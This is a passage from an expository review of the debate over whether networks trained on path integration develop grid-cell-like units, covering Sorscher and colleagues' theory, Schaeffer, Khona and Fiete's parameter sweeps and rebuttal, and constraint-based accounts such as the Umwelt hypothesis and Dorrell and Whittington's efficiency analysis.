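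Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) extended their earlier recurrent experiments in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. They trained a simple recurrent network with 4,096 hidden units to produce the activity of 512 centre-surround cells. Changing the units' nonlinearity to prevent negative activity raised the average grid score at every strength they tried for a penalty on large recurrent connections.

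The penalty also affected how the networks behaved in unfamiliar areas. When a wall was removed and the simulated animal moved beyond it, the hidden units in a network like the one Banino and colleagues used usually stayed at the values they had at the edge. Grid cells in the same situation keep firing at regular intervals. With a small penalty on its connections, the simple recurrent network kept tracking position and producing hexagonal patterns outside the arena.

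The trained network also approximated the geometry of a grid cell module. When Sorscher and colleagues searched for patterns of activity that the network could sustain without velocity input, they found a set that formed a torus. The match was incomplete because the six dimensions in which the torus was clearest accounted for 52% of the variation in activity. Many units with irregular rate maps accounted for part of the rest.

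### The encoding problem that the networks share

Sorscher and colleagues attribute the agreement to the fact that all three networks must produce their targets as weighted sums of hidden-unit activities. This is true whether the hidden activity comes from place-cell input or from a long sequence of velocities. Their theory models only this shared step, and determines which rate maps produce the target with the least error when hidden activity is limited.

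Consider a single hidden unit whose total squared activity over the floor is fixed. Let pᵢ(x) be the activity that target cell i should have when the animal is at position x. The correlation between the targets at positions x and x′ is

C(x, x′) = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(x) pᵢ(x′),

where n is the number of target cells. For two positions a few centimetres apart, C is large and positive, because much the same cells should be active at both. With centre-surround targets, C is negative at a somewhat greater distance, where cells that should be active at one position should be suppressed at the other. The best rate map g for the hidden unit is the one that maximises

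Σₓ Σₓ′ g(x) C(x, x′) g(x′).

This sum is large if the unit has similar activity at positions with similar targets and opposite activity at positions with opposing targets.

If the target cells cover the floor evenly, C depends only on the displacement between two positions. The natural components of the problem are then plane waves, which are patterns of parallel stripes whose activity rises and falls like a cosine. Any rate map is a sum of plane waves with different directions and wavelengths. Because C is the same everywhere on the floor, each wave in the map contributes to the total independently of the others. How much it contributes depends on a weight, which equals the square of that wave's strength in a single target bump. (Near the walls this is only approximately true.)

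Because the target bumps are circular, a wave's weight depends on its wavelength but not its direction. Each wave can be represented as a point on a plane. The point's direction from the origin is the wave's direction, and its distance from the origin is the wave's frequency in cycles per metre. If waves of one wavelength have the largest weight, their points form a ring around the origin.

A ring fixes the scale of the pattern but not its shape. A unit can combine waves from the ring into stripes, a square lattice, a hexagonal lattice or an irregular mixture, and all of these reconstruct the target equally well. This explains why the networks with centre-surround targets and no restriction on negative activity developed irregular patches.

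### A worked example in two dimensions

Whether there is a ring at all depends on the exact shape of the target. Take a centre-surround target in which the surround is twice as wide as the centre. If s is the width of the centre, the activity at distance r from the middle of the bump is

p(r) = A exp(−r²/2s²) − B exp(−r²/8s²),

where A is the height of the excitatory Gaussian and B the height of the suppressive one. The strength of a wave with wavelength L in this bump is proportional to

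A exp(−s²k²/2) − 4B exp(−2s²k²), with k = 2π/L.

The factor of 4 arises because a Gaussian twice as wide covers four times the area. The weight of the wave is the square of this expression.

Suppose the two Gaussians have equal heights, so A = B = 1. At zero frequency, which corresponds to uniform activity across the floor, the expression is 1 − 4 = −3 and the weight is 9. No other wave has as large a weight, so the best single rate map is uniform and no lattice has an advantage. Equal heights also make a poor centre-surround target, because the two Gaussians cancel in the middle and leave suppression everywhere else.

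If the height of the surround is reduced to B = 1/4, the two Gaussians have the same total mass. Excitation and suppression then balance over the whole floor, and the weight at zero frequency falls to 0. The weight is greatest where exp(3s²k²/2) = 4, which gives a wavelength of about 6.5s. If the centre is 12 cm wide, the waves with the greatest weight are 78 cm long. Neighbouring fields in a hexagonal lattice built from these waves are 91 cm apart, because the wavelength is the distance between rows of fields, which is shorter than the distance between neighbouring fields.

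The table gives the weights for s = 12 cm, along with those of a plain Gaussian that has no surround.

| Wavelength | Plain Gaussian | Surround of equal height | Surround of equal mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform activity | 1.00 | 9.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 cm | 0.87 | 4.32 | 0.03 |
| 120 cm | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| 78 cm | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| 55 cm | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 40 cm | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

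Only the balanced target, in the last column, has its largest weight at a wavelength that could form a lattice. The equal-height target also has a ring, near 55 cm, but the ring's weight is about a hundredth that of uniform activity.

Sorscher and colleagues built each target as a difference of two softmaxes, which automatically balances excitation and suppression. A softmax divides every cell's value by the total over all cells, so the values add up to 1. The difference between two softmaxes therefore adds up to 0 across the population at every position. The target's width, s, also determines the spacing of the lattice, since doubling s doubles the preferred wavelength.

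A plain Gaussian has its largest weight at zero frequency, so on an unlimited floor it would favour no lattice. In a small enclosure it can produce one, because only some waves fit inside. In the idealised square box that Sorscher and colleagues analyse, a whole number of cycles must fit along each side. For a box 220 cm wide, the longest available waves are 220, 156, 110, 98 and 78 cm. One hidden unit can represent the uniform component, and others then represent the waves with the next largest weight, which are 220 cm long and run parallel to the walls. Together these waves form a square lattice. The same happens with a centre-surround target if it is so wide that its ring contains only a few of the waves that fit.

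This exception explains the square lattices that all three networks developed with broad Gaussian targets. It also affects scale, since three of the first four wavelengths in the list differ by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, close to the ratio between successive modules in rats. Sorscher and colleagues saw clusters with these ratios in their simulations, but they doubt that this effect explains the modules in animals, because it results from their choice to simulate a square box with repeating edges.

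They attribute Cueva and Wei's rectangular lattices to the same effect of a small enclosure. That part of the explanation is less secure, because their own networks had place-cell targets, while Cueva and Wei's had coordinates, which violate an assumption of the theory. The correlation between two pairs of coordinates depends on how far both positions are from the origin, not just on the displacement between them, so the argument for plane waves does not apply.

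Banino and colleagues also used plain Gaussian targets, but extremely narrow ones. With s = 1 cm, a wave 28 cm long has 95% of the weight of uniform activity, so these targets barely favour any of the spacings they observed. Sorscher and colleagues obtained irregular patterns with these targets and argue that a few units will look hexagonal by chance. Regular hexagons can still emerge with a narrow Gaussian if something else supplies the ring. *On Path Integration of Grid Cells* (2020) describes a model with a sharp Gaussian target that develops hexagonal patterns. A separate condition confines each module to a ring by requiring, roughly, that a short step changes the code by the same amount in every direction. Other researchers have since disputed what Gaussian targets can produce in path-integrating networks, and *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (Sorscher,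 Mel and colleagues, 2022) replies to them.

### Why non-negative activity selects hexagons

Once a ring exists, many patterns are tied for best, so even a slight additional constraint can determine which is best. Banning negative activity is one such constraint. Every plane wave dips as far below zero as it rises above it, but some combinations of waves have tall peaks and shallow troughs. The next table compares three combinations, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

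| Combination of waves from the ring | Highest activity | Lowest activity |
|---|---|---|
| One wave (stripes) | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| Two waves at right angles (square lattice) | 2.00 | −2.00 |
| Three waves with directions 120 degrees apart (hexagonal lattice) | 2.45 | −1.22 |

The hexagonal lattice has the shallowest troughs, so it violates the constraint against negative values least. In a square lattice, the troughs are as deep as the peaks are high.

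To prove the general result, Sorscher and colleagues replace the strict ban with a mild penalty on negative activity and approximate the penalty by a polynomial in g. The cubic term is the first that affects which pattern is best, because it is the first that distinguishes a pattern from the same pattern with peaks and troughs exchanged. Its effect depends on the average of g³ over the floor. When g is a sum of waves, g³ contains products of three waves. Such a product averages to zero unless the arrows that represent the three waves, drawn from the origin, sum to zero. Because all arrows to the ring have the same length, three of them can sum to zero only if they point 120 degrees apart. The best pattern therefore consists of three equally strong waves in these directions. Their peaks also have to coincide, which yields the regular hexagonal lattice.

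The proof applies to more than firing rates, because any nonlinearity that treats positive and negative activity differently can introduce a cubic term. In simulations, several of these nonlinearities produced hexagons, while those that treat positive and negative activity alike produced square lattices. This may help explain why Banino and colleagues, whose 512 units could take negative values, did not obtain regular hexagons throughout.

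The proof is cleanest for a single unit. In a network with many units, they cannot all use waves from one ring, so some have to use slightly longer or shorter waves. This widens the ring into a band, which makes triangles with unequal sides possible. Sorscher and colleagues compared the hexagonal solution with one rival, stripes combined with stripes of half the wavelength. Hexagons score about 1.63 on the cubic term and the rival at most 1.5, a fairly small margin. A large share of the maps in their simulations were still hexagonal, and they came in several sizes.

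The theory also connects trained networks with the hand-designed kind that Burak and Fiete simulated. If training adjusts a rate map step by step, the map changes according to

dg/dt = −λg + Cg,

where λ is a constant that keeps activity from growing without limit. Positions whose targets are similar reinforce each other's activity, and positions whose targets are opposed suppress it. With non-negative activity, this has the same stable solutions as the equation for a hand-designed network in which the connections between neurons take the place of C. Centre-surround connections produce hexagonal patterns across a sheet of neurons for the same mathematical reason that centre-surround targets produce hexagonal rate maps across a floor.

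This result supports the convergence view because it explains why an LSTM, a simple recurrent network and a network with no recurrence develop similar grid-like patterns, and it implies that many other architectures will too. A network only needs to encode a balanced centre-surround target efficiently, through a weighted sum of non-negative activities. Path integration is not required, since the single-layer network develops hexagonal patterns without it. Sorscher and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain how recurrent networks learn to stabilise and update their patterns. The theory establishes convergence among systems that share a target and a constraint on activity. Extending it to every capable navigator would also require evidence that capable navigators generally share both.

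### What the researchers concluded about brains

Cueva and Wei concluded that grid cells, border cells and other entorhinal cells "may be a natural solution for representing space efficiently" in circuits dominated by recurrent connections. They considered the general agreement between their units and recorded neurons strong evidence for this. The role of the metabolic cost in their experiment supports the idea that efficiency matters. However, they pointed out that grid-like activity is far from the sparsest solution, since a code with a single patch of activity per unit would keep more units silent.

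In *Navigating with grid-like representations in artificial agents*, a summary for general readers, Banino, Kumaran and colleagues (2018) described a "striking convergence" between their network's activity and the neural activity of foraging mammals. They contrasted their network's hexagonal patterns, which appeared in both square and circular arenas, with the lattices in Cueva and Wei's network, which followed the shape of the enclosure. Their main conclusion was that the agent's performance supports the theory that a brain can use grid cells to compute the direction and distance to a goal, by comparing the grid code for its current location with the code for the goal.

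Banino and colleagues were more cautious about where grid cells come from. In the supplement to their main paper, they state that they did not design the experiments to show how grid cells develop, because the brain may not learn by the algorithm they used. They say only that the findings fit a broader view that the representations in a brain region result from optimising for tasks that matter to the animal, such as path integration.

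Sorscher and colleagues concluded that hexagonal grids arise in networks that learn to path-integrate under two simple biological constraints: non-negative firing and a centre-surround input to place cells. In their interpretation, grid cells excite the place cells for the animal's current position and inhibit those for neighbouring positions. They also caution that grid cells do not show that a system path-integrates, because the single-layer network has grid-like units but does not path-integrate. In the earlier paper they had noted that the mathematics applies to any continuous variables, so a network that tracks the pitch and volume of a sound should develop the same patterns.

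A network trained on place-cell activity is given a code for position that a young animal would have to acquire for itself. Sorscher and colleagues regard the place-cell target as a way to explore possible networks, not as a model of development. They add that any set of stable spatial responses with the same correlations would work equally well as a target. They suggest looking next for a framework in which grid and place cells emerge together. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) presents such a model, building on earlier findings that networks trained to reproduce sensory observations develop place-like activity, while networks trained to path-integrate develop grid-like activity. In the combined model, place cells appear before grid cells, as they do in young rats.

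## The view that modelers' choices produce the resemblance

Sorscher and colleagues trained their networks to track position and to report it in a centre-surround format. Critics believe that the format produced the grid-like units and that tracking position contributed little. The main evidence comes from *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), in which Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration while varying the choices that earlier modellers had made.

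They dispute two common claims about such models. The first is that a network whose units match neurons reveals which task shaped the brain. The second is that training a network on a sensible task can predict neural responses not yet observed. In their view, neither claim holds unless the modeller also supplies the brain's inductive biases. An inductive bias is anything in a learner's design or training that makes it prefer one solution over others that fit equally well.

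### A sweep of more than 11,000 networks

Each network learned the standard path-integration task in a simulated box 2.2 metres square. Schaeffer and colleagues combined four recurrent architectures, including the simple recurrent network and the LSTM, with four nonlinearities, three training algorithms and five types of target. They also varied dropout, the initial weights, the penalty on large weights and the random seed. For targets made of bumps of activity, they varied the bumps' width, the size and strength of the surround, and the number of bumps per output.

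Training every combination would have taken too much computation, so they concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grid-like units before. They also used a lenient criterion for success. A network counted as possibly having grid-like units if even one hidden unit had a grid score above 0.8, although a rate map with triangular symmetry can score highly without containing a repeating pattern. A network counted as having learned path integration if its position error was below 10 cm.

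*Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), from MIT's McGovern Institute, where Fiete works, reports that nearly 90% of the networks learned path integration, and only about 10% of those had even one possible grid-like unit. The 10% depends on which settings the researchers included, so it is not the probability that a path-integrating network will develop grid-like units. The researchers raised it by searching near earlier successes and lowered it by including targets that never yield lattices. But thousands of networks learned to path-integrate without developing even one possible grid-like unit, so learning path integration is not sufficient to produce them.

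### How the training target affects the result

The differences between targets are more informative than the overall percentage. Networks learned to path-integrate with every type of target, but whether they formed lattices depended on which target the researchers chose.

| Training target | Lattices in the hidden units |
|---|---|
| x- and y-coordinates | None |
| Distance and angle from a fixed point (polar coordinates) | None |
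| Gaussian bumps | None |
| Difference of Gaussians with equal heights | None |
| Difference of Gaussians, with heights in the range that should favour lattices | 1 run in 1,086 did as well as networks trained on a difference of softmaxes |
| Difference of softmaxes, centre 12 cm wide | Yes, usually with a single cluster of spacings |

The result for coordinates seems to contradict Cueva and Wei, whose networks developed mostly rectangular lattices with this target. The grid score is negative for a square lattice, but this probably does not fully explain the difference, because Schaeffer and colleagues report finding neither square nor hexagonal lattices with coordinate targets. A likelier explanation is that Cueva and Wei added noise to every unit and penalised its activity, and saw no lattices when they left out either one. Schaeffer and colleagues list dropout and a penalty on weights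 among their settings, but not these two conditions. If this is the reason, coordinates can yield lattices, which would limit the critics' result for this target but support their larger claim that something other than path integration is responsible.

Even the successful networks lacked some properties of the grid system. Almost all of them had a single module, whereas animals have several. Researchers have since obtained several modules with other training objectives. The modeler also determined the module's spacing by choosing the target width, since wider targets produced wider lattices, so the spacing cannot serve as a prediction about brains. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to imitate a series of modules by increasing the target width in small steps, but the ratios between successive spacings were closer to 1 than to the ratio of about 1.4 found in rats.

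Small details of the centre-surround target also affect whether lattices form. Schaeffer and colleagues found that several papers described a difference of two Gaussians with equal heights, while their code computed a difference of softmaxes. Equal heights favour uniform activity, and networks trained on such targets formed no lattices. Sorscher and colleagues do give the softmax formula in the methods section of their 2023 article, where they describe its difference from a pair of Gaussians as a slightly different normalisation.

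The formula for the weight of a wave also shows which height ratios should work. If the surround is twice as wide as the centre, some wave outweighs uniform activity only when the excitatory Gaussian is between about 2.8 and 16 times as high as the suppressive one. With a centre 12 cm wide in a 2.2 m box, the upper limit falls to about 13, because above that the favoured wave is too long for the box. This agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues, who calculated that the workable range spans less than a factor of ten.

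As the theory predicts, their networks formed no lattices outside the range, but most networks inside it formed none either. In the densest search, only one of 1,086 runs succeeded. Its height ratio was 3.57, close to the value of 4 at which excitation and suppression balance. Two other networks with the same settings but different random seeds scored poorly. For targets of this kind, a suitable ring of wavelengths seems to be necessary for lattices but not sufficient.

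Results still vary with the seed in newer models. Across ten runs, the network in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* produced an average of 30 grid-like units (standard deviation 19.2) and 299 place-like units (standard deviation 4.9). Some of this variation may come from the threshold used to classify units as grid-like.

### The reply and the rebuttal

In November 2022, Sorscher and colleagues replied that hexagonal grid cells "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should". On this view, the many failures in the sweep confirm the theory, because most of the networks did not meet its conditions.

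The two sides agree that path integration alone is not enough to produce grid-like responses. In the brief summary at the front of their 2023 article, Sorscher and colleagues call both non-negative firing and centre-surround outputs essential, but the highlights on the same page mention only path integration and non-negative firing. The critics consider this omission misleading because they regard the centre-surround outputs as decisive. They add that these outputs do not make path integration more accurate, so the task gives no reason to choose them.

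The critics Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) responded to the reply in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. Their rebuttal describes the reply's simulations in some detail, though from an opponent's perspective. They say the reply misreads the original study as an accusation of hidden fine-tuning. They accept that all deep learning requires tuning, but object that modellers chose an implausible output format to obtain lattices, then presented the lattices as a natural consequence of learning to navigate.

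In notes accompanying its code, Fiete's research group, FieteLab, writes that it could not reproduce key findings from the 2019 paper by Sorscher and colleagues in its original study. It adds that Sorscher's group released more code only after that study had been reviewed, and that FieteLab rewrote this code so that it could vary the settings.

**Target width.** In a summary of the original study, Schaeffer and colleagues said that a centre width of 12 cm works well while 11 and 13 cm do not. The reply tested widths from 11 to 13 cm and reported that the result was robust. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this range is too narrow, since their own sweep ran from 8 to 20 cm. The only other difference they could find in the published settings was network size, which was 4,096 hidden units in the reply and 1,024 in the original study. They repeated the wider sweep with 4,096 units and again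 found that grid-like tuning depended strongly on the width.

The narrow range was a fair test of the specific claim about 11 and 13 cm, but it did not test the wider claim. Both sets of results could be right if large networks tolerate a change of 1 cm but not of several. The theory does not obviously predict such sensitivity. It implies that a width of 8 cm, with a surround twice as wide as the centre, should give fields about 60 cm apart, which would fit easily in the box.

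The 2023 article lists a centre width of 20 cm for its main network, which according to the theory would place neighbouring fields about 150 cm apart. But Sorscher and colleagues also report that the network's activity cycled several times as the simulated animal crossed the 2.2 m box, which suggests a much shorter spacing. The listed width may therefore not be the one that produced the published patterns.

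If plain Gaussian bumps could produce lattices, the set of suitable targets would be larger and easier to defend biologically, since these bumps have no ring of suppression. In new code released with the reply, a network trained on Gaussian targets developed square lattices. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this network was an LSTM followed by a separate layer with 50% dropout, much like the design Banino and colleagues had used, rather than the simple recurrent network of the earlier papers.

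Lattices disappeared when the critics reduced the dropout, lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) or switched to a different training algorithm. Changing the dropout or the algorithm did not make path integration less accurate. The rebuttal is inconsistent about the learning rate. According to its main text, lowering the rate did not affect accuracy either, but according to an appendix caption, a high rate improves path integration.

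The critics also trained simple recurrent networks on Gaussian targets with widths from 5 to 50 cm. The networks scored no better for lattice symmetry than filtered random noise, whether or not hidden activity could be negative. Xu and colleagues, an independent group, had obtained lattices from Gaussian targets only after adding a condition on how the code represents distance.

The theory helps explain why settings such as dropout could matter so much here. Sorscher and colleagues list a width of 5 cm for the Gaussian target in their LSTM experiment, and Banino and colleagues used even narrower targets. Targets this narrow barely distinguish between long waves, so other parts of the training procedure can determine the pattern.

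According to the theory, preventing negative activity should favour hexagonal lattices over square ones. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with the best difference-of-softmaxes targets and three random seeds. When they switched to a nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero, scores for hexagonal symmetry rose, but scores for square symmetry rose more. The same networks contained both kinds of lattice. Insufficient training is unlikely to explain this, because Schaeffer and colleagues trained their networks 20 times as long as Sorscher and colleagues had.

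This result shows that non-negative activity selects hexagons less reliably in a trained network than in the proof. It does not contradict the proof, which identifies the best rate map for a single unit under idealised conditions. Sorscher and colleagues also state that non-hexagonal maps are possible but not optimal.

The critics argue that these mismatches arise because the theory describes how to encode a given target, not how a recurrent network learns. The theory assumes from the start that hidden activity depends only on position. A recurrent network has to learn this, since two paths to the same place will at first leave it in different states. The theory also assumes that the output weights are always optimal for the current hidden activity, although training adjusts both together.

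Another assumption is that the rate maps of different hidden units are uncorrelated. Grid cells within a module violate this because many have nearly the same phase, so their maps overlap heavily. Sorscher and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that the output weights can undo any reversible mixing of the hidden units, so any set of maps can be replaced with uncorrelated ones. But this holds only if activity can be negative, because mixing non-negative maps until they are uncorrelated generally produces negative values. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the theory, taken literally, would give a 4,096-unit network perhaps hundreds of different spacings, far more than trained networks or rodents have.

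The theory is better at predicting which targets will fail than which will succeed. Sorscher and colleagues correctly say it predicted that equal-height targets would fail, but their word "precisely" is too strong, because some networks met the theory's conditions and still formed no lattices.

### Whether a brain could meet the conditions

Lattices are rare in parameter sweeps, but they could still be likely in a brain. A brain's parameters are not drawn at random from a modeller's list, and they could be the ones that lattices require. Sorscher and colleagues come close to this argument when they point out that the targets need not be place cells.

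This is a reasonable defence of the theory as an account of mammals, but it weakens the case for universality. If grid cells depend on particular parameters, a capable navigator with different parameters need not develop them. The defence also makes the centre-surround target a testable claim about the brain.

Real place cells differ from the targets. Their fields vary in size and shape, and many cells have more than one field, with a maximum of 20 according to the McGovern Institute. The fields also cluster around borders, landmarks and rewards, so they do not cover the floor evenly. Place cell firing also shows no ring of suppression.

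Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether such differences matter by taking the settings that were best for grid-like units and making the targets more varied. Each output had one bump plus a random number of others, three on average. Bump widths ranged from 6 cm to 1 m, and the surround was 1.25 to 4.5 times as wide as the centre. The networks tracked position as accurately as before, but grid-like units no longer appeared.

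Sorscher and colleagues could accept this result, because their theory also gives reason to expect it. Bumps of different widths favour waves of different lengths, so mixing widths blurs the ring of preferred wavelengths. For most of the widths in this experiment, the favoured wave would be too long to fit in the box. Giving each output several bumps should interfere less with lattice formation. If the bumps are scattered at random and excitation balances suppression, the correlation between two positions still depends mainly on the distance between them. The experiment combined both changes, so it does not show that having several bumps per output would prevent lattices on its own.

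The remaining question is whether the relevant activity in the brain has the required correlations. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) examined the theory's assumptions that place cells as a population represent all parts of the floor alike and that individual place cells have centre-surround tuning. According to the critics' rebuttal, the study showed that both assumptions are biologically unlikely. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that grid cells in animals probably have a different origin from grid-like units in trained networks.

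One response is that the surround may be in the inputs to place cells rather than in their firing, which is how Sorscher and colleagues describe it. A neuron that receives more inhibition than excitation is silent, so a ring of suppression could exist without showing up in the cell's rate map. This would answer the objection about individual tuning, but not the objections about uneven coverage and mixed widths.

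### Many objectives, many solutions

Schaeffer and colleagues also argue, more generally, that a match between a trained network and a brain does not show that both were optimising the same objective, because different objectives can share a solution. They add that since one objective can have many solutions, even a network trained on the brain's true objective may solve it differently.

There is good evidence that different objectives can lead to grid-like units. The single-layer network, for example, develops them without path-integrating. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* lists other models in which constraints such as high capacity and the preservation of distances were sufficient. A biologist therefore cannot infer from grid cells alone that the entorhinal cortex evolved for path integration.

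But if many different objectives lead to hexagonal lattices, a learner is more likely to develop them whatever it is optimising. This half of the argument therefore supports universality, provided that capable learners generally face the constraints involved.

The claim that one objective has many solutions is more damaging to universality. For a network whose nonlinearity σ leaves its input unchanged, a short calculation shows how large the set of solutions is. The update is then

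g(t + 1) = W g(t) + I a(t) + b,

and the output is R g(t), where R contains the output weights. Take any invertible matrix M and define new hidden activities h(t) = M g(t). These follow the update

h(t + 1) = (M W M⁻¹) h(t) + M I a(t) + M b,

and the output weights R M⁻¹ produce exactly the same output as before. The new network is therefore just as good at path integration for every M, but each of its units mixes the rate maps of the old ones. If one version has hexagonal units, infinitely many others do not.

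A nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero rules out most of these exact substitutions. Renumbering the units or rescaling each by a positive factor still works, but a general rotation does not. Networks can still find very different codes that are accurate enough, as the sweep showed. The model in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* also path-integrates without grid-like units. The paper concludes that if grid cells do take part in path integration, a network needs further tasks or constraints to learn them.

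Later work supports this view. *Hexagons all the way down* describes the connection between path integration and grid-like units in the early trained networks as weak. It reports that the patterns improve when training also rewards a code that preserves angles and scales all distances equally, and that every unit in one such model was grid-like.

Non-uniqueness also affects how strongly a successful match supports a model. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London who was not involved in the study, told the McGovern Institute that "postdiction" is less powerful than prediction. A network has many parameters, so it is not very surprising when researchers get one to reproduce a known result. Schaeffer and colleagues think it highly unlikely that models trained on path integration would have led anyone to predict grid cells before their discovery. They contrast these models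 with hand-designed attractor networks, which researchers used to predict that pairs of grid cells would keep the same relationship across environments and behavioural states, as experiments later confirmed.

The critics accept that some convergence can occur. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that if a task requires a system to represent a few underlying variables, those variables may appear in any system that solves it. Their example is finding ripe apples in colour photographs. Any successful system will represent round red objects in some form, so a researcher could correctly predict from a trained network that a brain does too. But a large population can represent the same variables in many ways, and which one a brain uses depends on energy use, the number of neurons, the needs of other brain regions and evolutionary accidents. They expect individual units to match only if the demands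 of the task outweigh all such differences.

For navigation, this concession covers position. The concession is compatible with the arguments of Huh and colleagues and of Wentworth and Lorell, but not with the stricter universality claim of Olah and colleagues. It does not extend to the torus formed by a grid module's activity, because a place code represents position without a torus. A network and a brain could therefore both represent position because the task requires it, but differ in the geometry of their codes and in their individual units.

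## The view that convergence depends on shared constraints

The sweeps by Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a modeller's settings largely determine whether a path-integrating network develops lattices. A supporter of universality could reply that such settings matter less as systems become more capable. A middle position treats the settings as the explanation, holding that two systems form the same code if they share the same task and limits, and different codes otherwise.

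### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

Biologists use the German word "Umwelt" for the part of the world that an organism can sense and act on, and that matters to it. A bee's Umwelt includes ultraviolet light but not red. Bosch and colleagues propose that a system's Umwelt determines what it represents. Their constraints include an animal's surroundings, senses, means of movement, goals and energy supply. For an artificial network, the equivalents are its architecture, training data and training objective. They expect two systems to share some representations where their constraints overlap.

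This hypothesis allows for universal representations. Echolocation, vision and touch can all reveal a solid obstacle, so perhaps every animal that moves around represents obstacles. Bosch and colleagues would attribute this to a constraint these animals share rather than to convergence on a single best model of the world.

The two views differ most clearly in how they explain differences between systems. Bosch and colleagues argue that universality implies an "Anna Karenina scenario", in which good representations are all alike, as happy families are in Tolstoy's novel, and differences are errors peculiar to each system. The Umwelt hypothesis predicts that many differences are systematic, because systems with the same constraints will differ from other systems in the same way.

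Bosch and colleagues note that mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor and humans have three, but this difference does not decide between the views. The convergence proof by Huh and colleagues assumes that every sensor preserves all information about events, so it does not apply to animals whose eyes detect different things. Comparisons between systems that see the same pictures are more relevant. Most conventionally trained vision networks recognise objects largely by texture, while people rely more on overall shape, and networks that perform better do not always match the brain better. These findings are difficult to reconcile with the idea that greater capability brings convergence.

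Bosch and colleagues also offer an explanation for the matches researchers have found between networks and human brains. People took the photographs, named the categories and designed the architectures, so the networks already have a largely human Umwelt. They propose training networks on much more varied data and objectives to see where the agreement ends.

The hypothesis is hard to refute in its general form because no two systems share every constraint, so a supporter can always attribute a mismatch to one that differs. To make it testable, researchers have to name the constraints first and work out which code those constraints favour. Theorists of grid cells have done this in more detail than most, though Bosch and colleagues do not discuss grid cells.

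### Why a grid code is not the best code for position alone

Dorrell and Whittington argue that grid cells are the most efficient code for position when the code must also support path integration, but that other codes are more efficient without that requirement.

The cells in a grid module fire in shifted copies of the same lattice, so their patterns all repeat at the same distances, and the module cannot distinguish positions one period apart, however many cells it has. Rotating or stretching some of the lattices would remove the ambiguity, as would replacing them with patterns that aren't lattices.

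Grouping cells into modules reduces the number of positions they can represent. In the earlier example, 16 cells in three modules represent 140 positions on a track. If any three of the cells could be active together, there would be 560 combinations. Each cell would then have several irregularly spaced fields, as many place cells do in large environments.

Some theories produce hexagonal patterns without path integration, such as the single-layer network that compresses centre-surround place-cell activity. Others rely on the fact that arranging a limited number of points in a hexagonal lattice minimizes the average distance from locations on a floor to the nearest point. In a model by Mok and Love, place cells represent clusters of similar experiences, and grid cells measure how well the nearest cluster fits the current experience. Ginosar and colleagues treat firing fields as particles that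 repel each other when close and attract each other at intermediate distances. Dorrell and Whittington object that none of these models naturally explains why a group of cells shares a lattice and differs only in phase.

### What path integration requires of a code

The 560 combinations would be hard to update because each one needs its own transition, as in any code made of scattered fields, whereas the grid code on the track needs only 16 connections to handle a step forward.

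Dorrell and Whittington express the requirement for easy updating as

g(x + d) = W(d) g(x).

Here g(x) lists the activity of every neuron at position x, d is a movement, and W(d) is a matrix of connection strengths. The matrix depends on the movement but not on where the animal is, so the matrix for "one step north" must turn the activity at any position into the activity one step north of it.

This is a severe restriction. A matrix for 16 neurons is completely determined by what it does to 16 independent patterns of activity, so it cannot also satisfy hundreds of unrelated requirements. Waves do satisfy the restriction, because

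cos(k(x + d)) = cos(kd) cos(kx) − sin(kd) sin(kx).

The shifted wave is a mixture of a cosine and a sine, in proportions that depend on d but not on x. Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022) use group theory in *Actionable Neural Representations* to show that the whole code must be a sum of such waves plus a constant. They call such a code actionable because it encodes what each action does as well as where the animal is. Each wave needs both a sine and a cosine, so N neurons can carry fewer than N/2 waves.

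A place code can also meet the requirement if there are enough neurons. A narrow bump of activity on a large floor is a sum of very many waves, and a large population can represent them all. With fewer neurons, a code that updates in this way has to reuse a small set of waves, so its patterns tend to repeat.

### How the measure of distinguishability changes the best code

The remaining choice is how to score a code's ability to tell positions apart. A simple score is the squared distance between the activity patterns for two positions. If all patterns have the same total squared activity, this score is a linear function of the two patterns' dot product, so Dorrell and Whittington call it linear.

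Their nonlinear alternative penalises confusion. The best code is the one that minimises

L = ∬ exp(−‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² / 2σ²) χ(x, x′) p(x) p(x′) dx dx′.

The exponential is close to 1 if the patterns for x and x′ are nearly identical and close to 0 if the patterns are much further apart than σ. Here σ acts as a noise level. The factor χ is small for neighbouring positions, since confusing them matters little. The factor p is larger for positions the animal visits often. The integral adds up the confusion over all pairs of positions.

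Suppose a change to the code could move the patterns in one of two pairs further apart by σ. The patterns in the first pair are 0.5σ apart and easily confused, while those in the second are 3σ apart and already distinct. The linear score improves by 2σ² if the change separates the confusable pair and by 7σ² if it separates the distinct one, so it favours the less useful change. The exponential falls by 0.56 for the confusable pair and by only 0.01 for the distinct one.

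The choice of measure determines whether further modules are worthwhile. On the track, the module with period 4 responds identically at positions 3 and 7, and adding the module with period 5 separates them. The nonlinear measure gives a large reward for resolving such ambiguities, whereas the linear measure gives more reward for separating positions that the first module already distinguishes.

Dorrell and Whittington optimised codes under each combination of conditions. They required activity to be non-negative and fixed its total squared value across the population.

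| Number of neurons | Measure of distinguishability | Best code without path integration | Best code with path integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| More neurons than positions | Linear or nonlinear | Place cells | Place cells |
| Few | Linear | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Few | Nonlinear | Place cells with several scattered fields | Several modules of grid cells |

Only one combination of conditions in the table produces the arrangement found in rats, which supports the middle position over universality. Huh and colleagues expect larger networks to converge because they can express the best representation, but here the best representation changes as the population grows. With unlimited capacity, capable navigators would converge on place cells.

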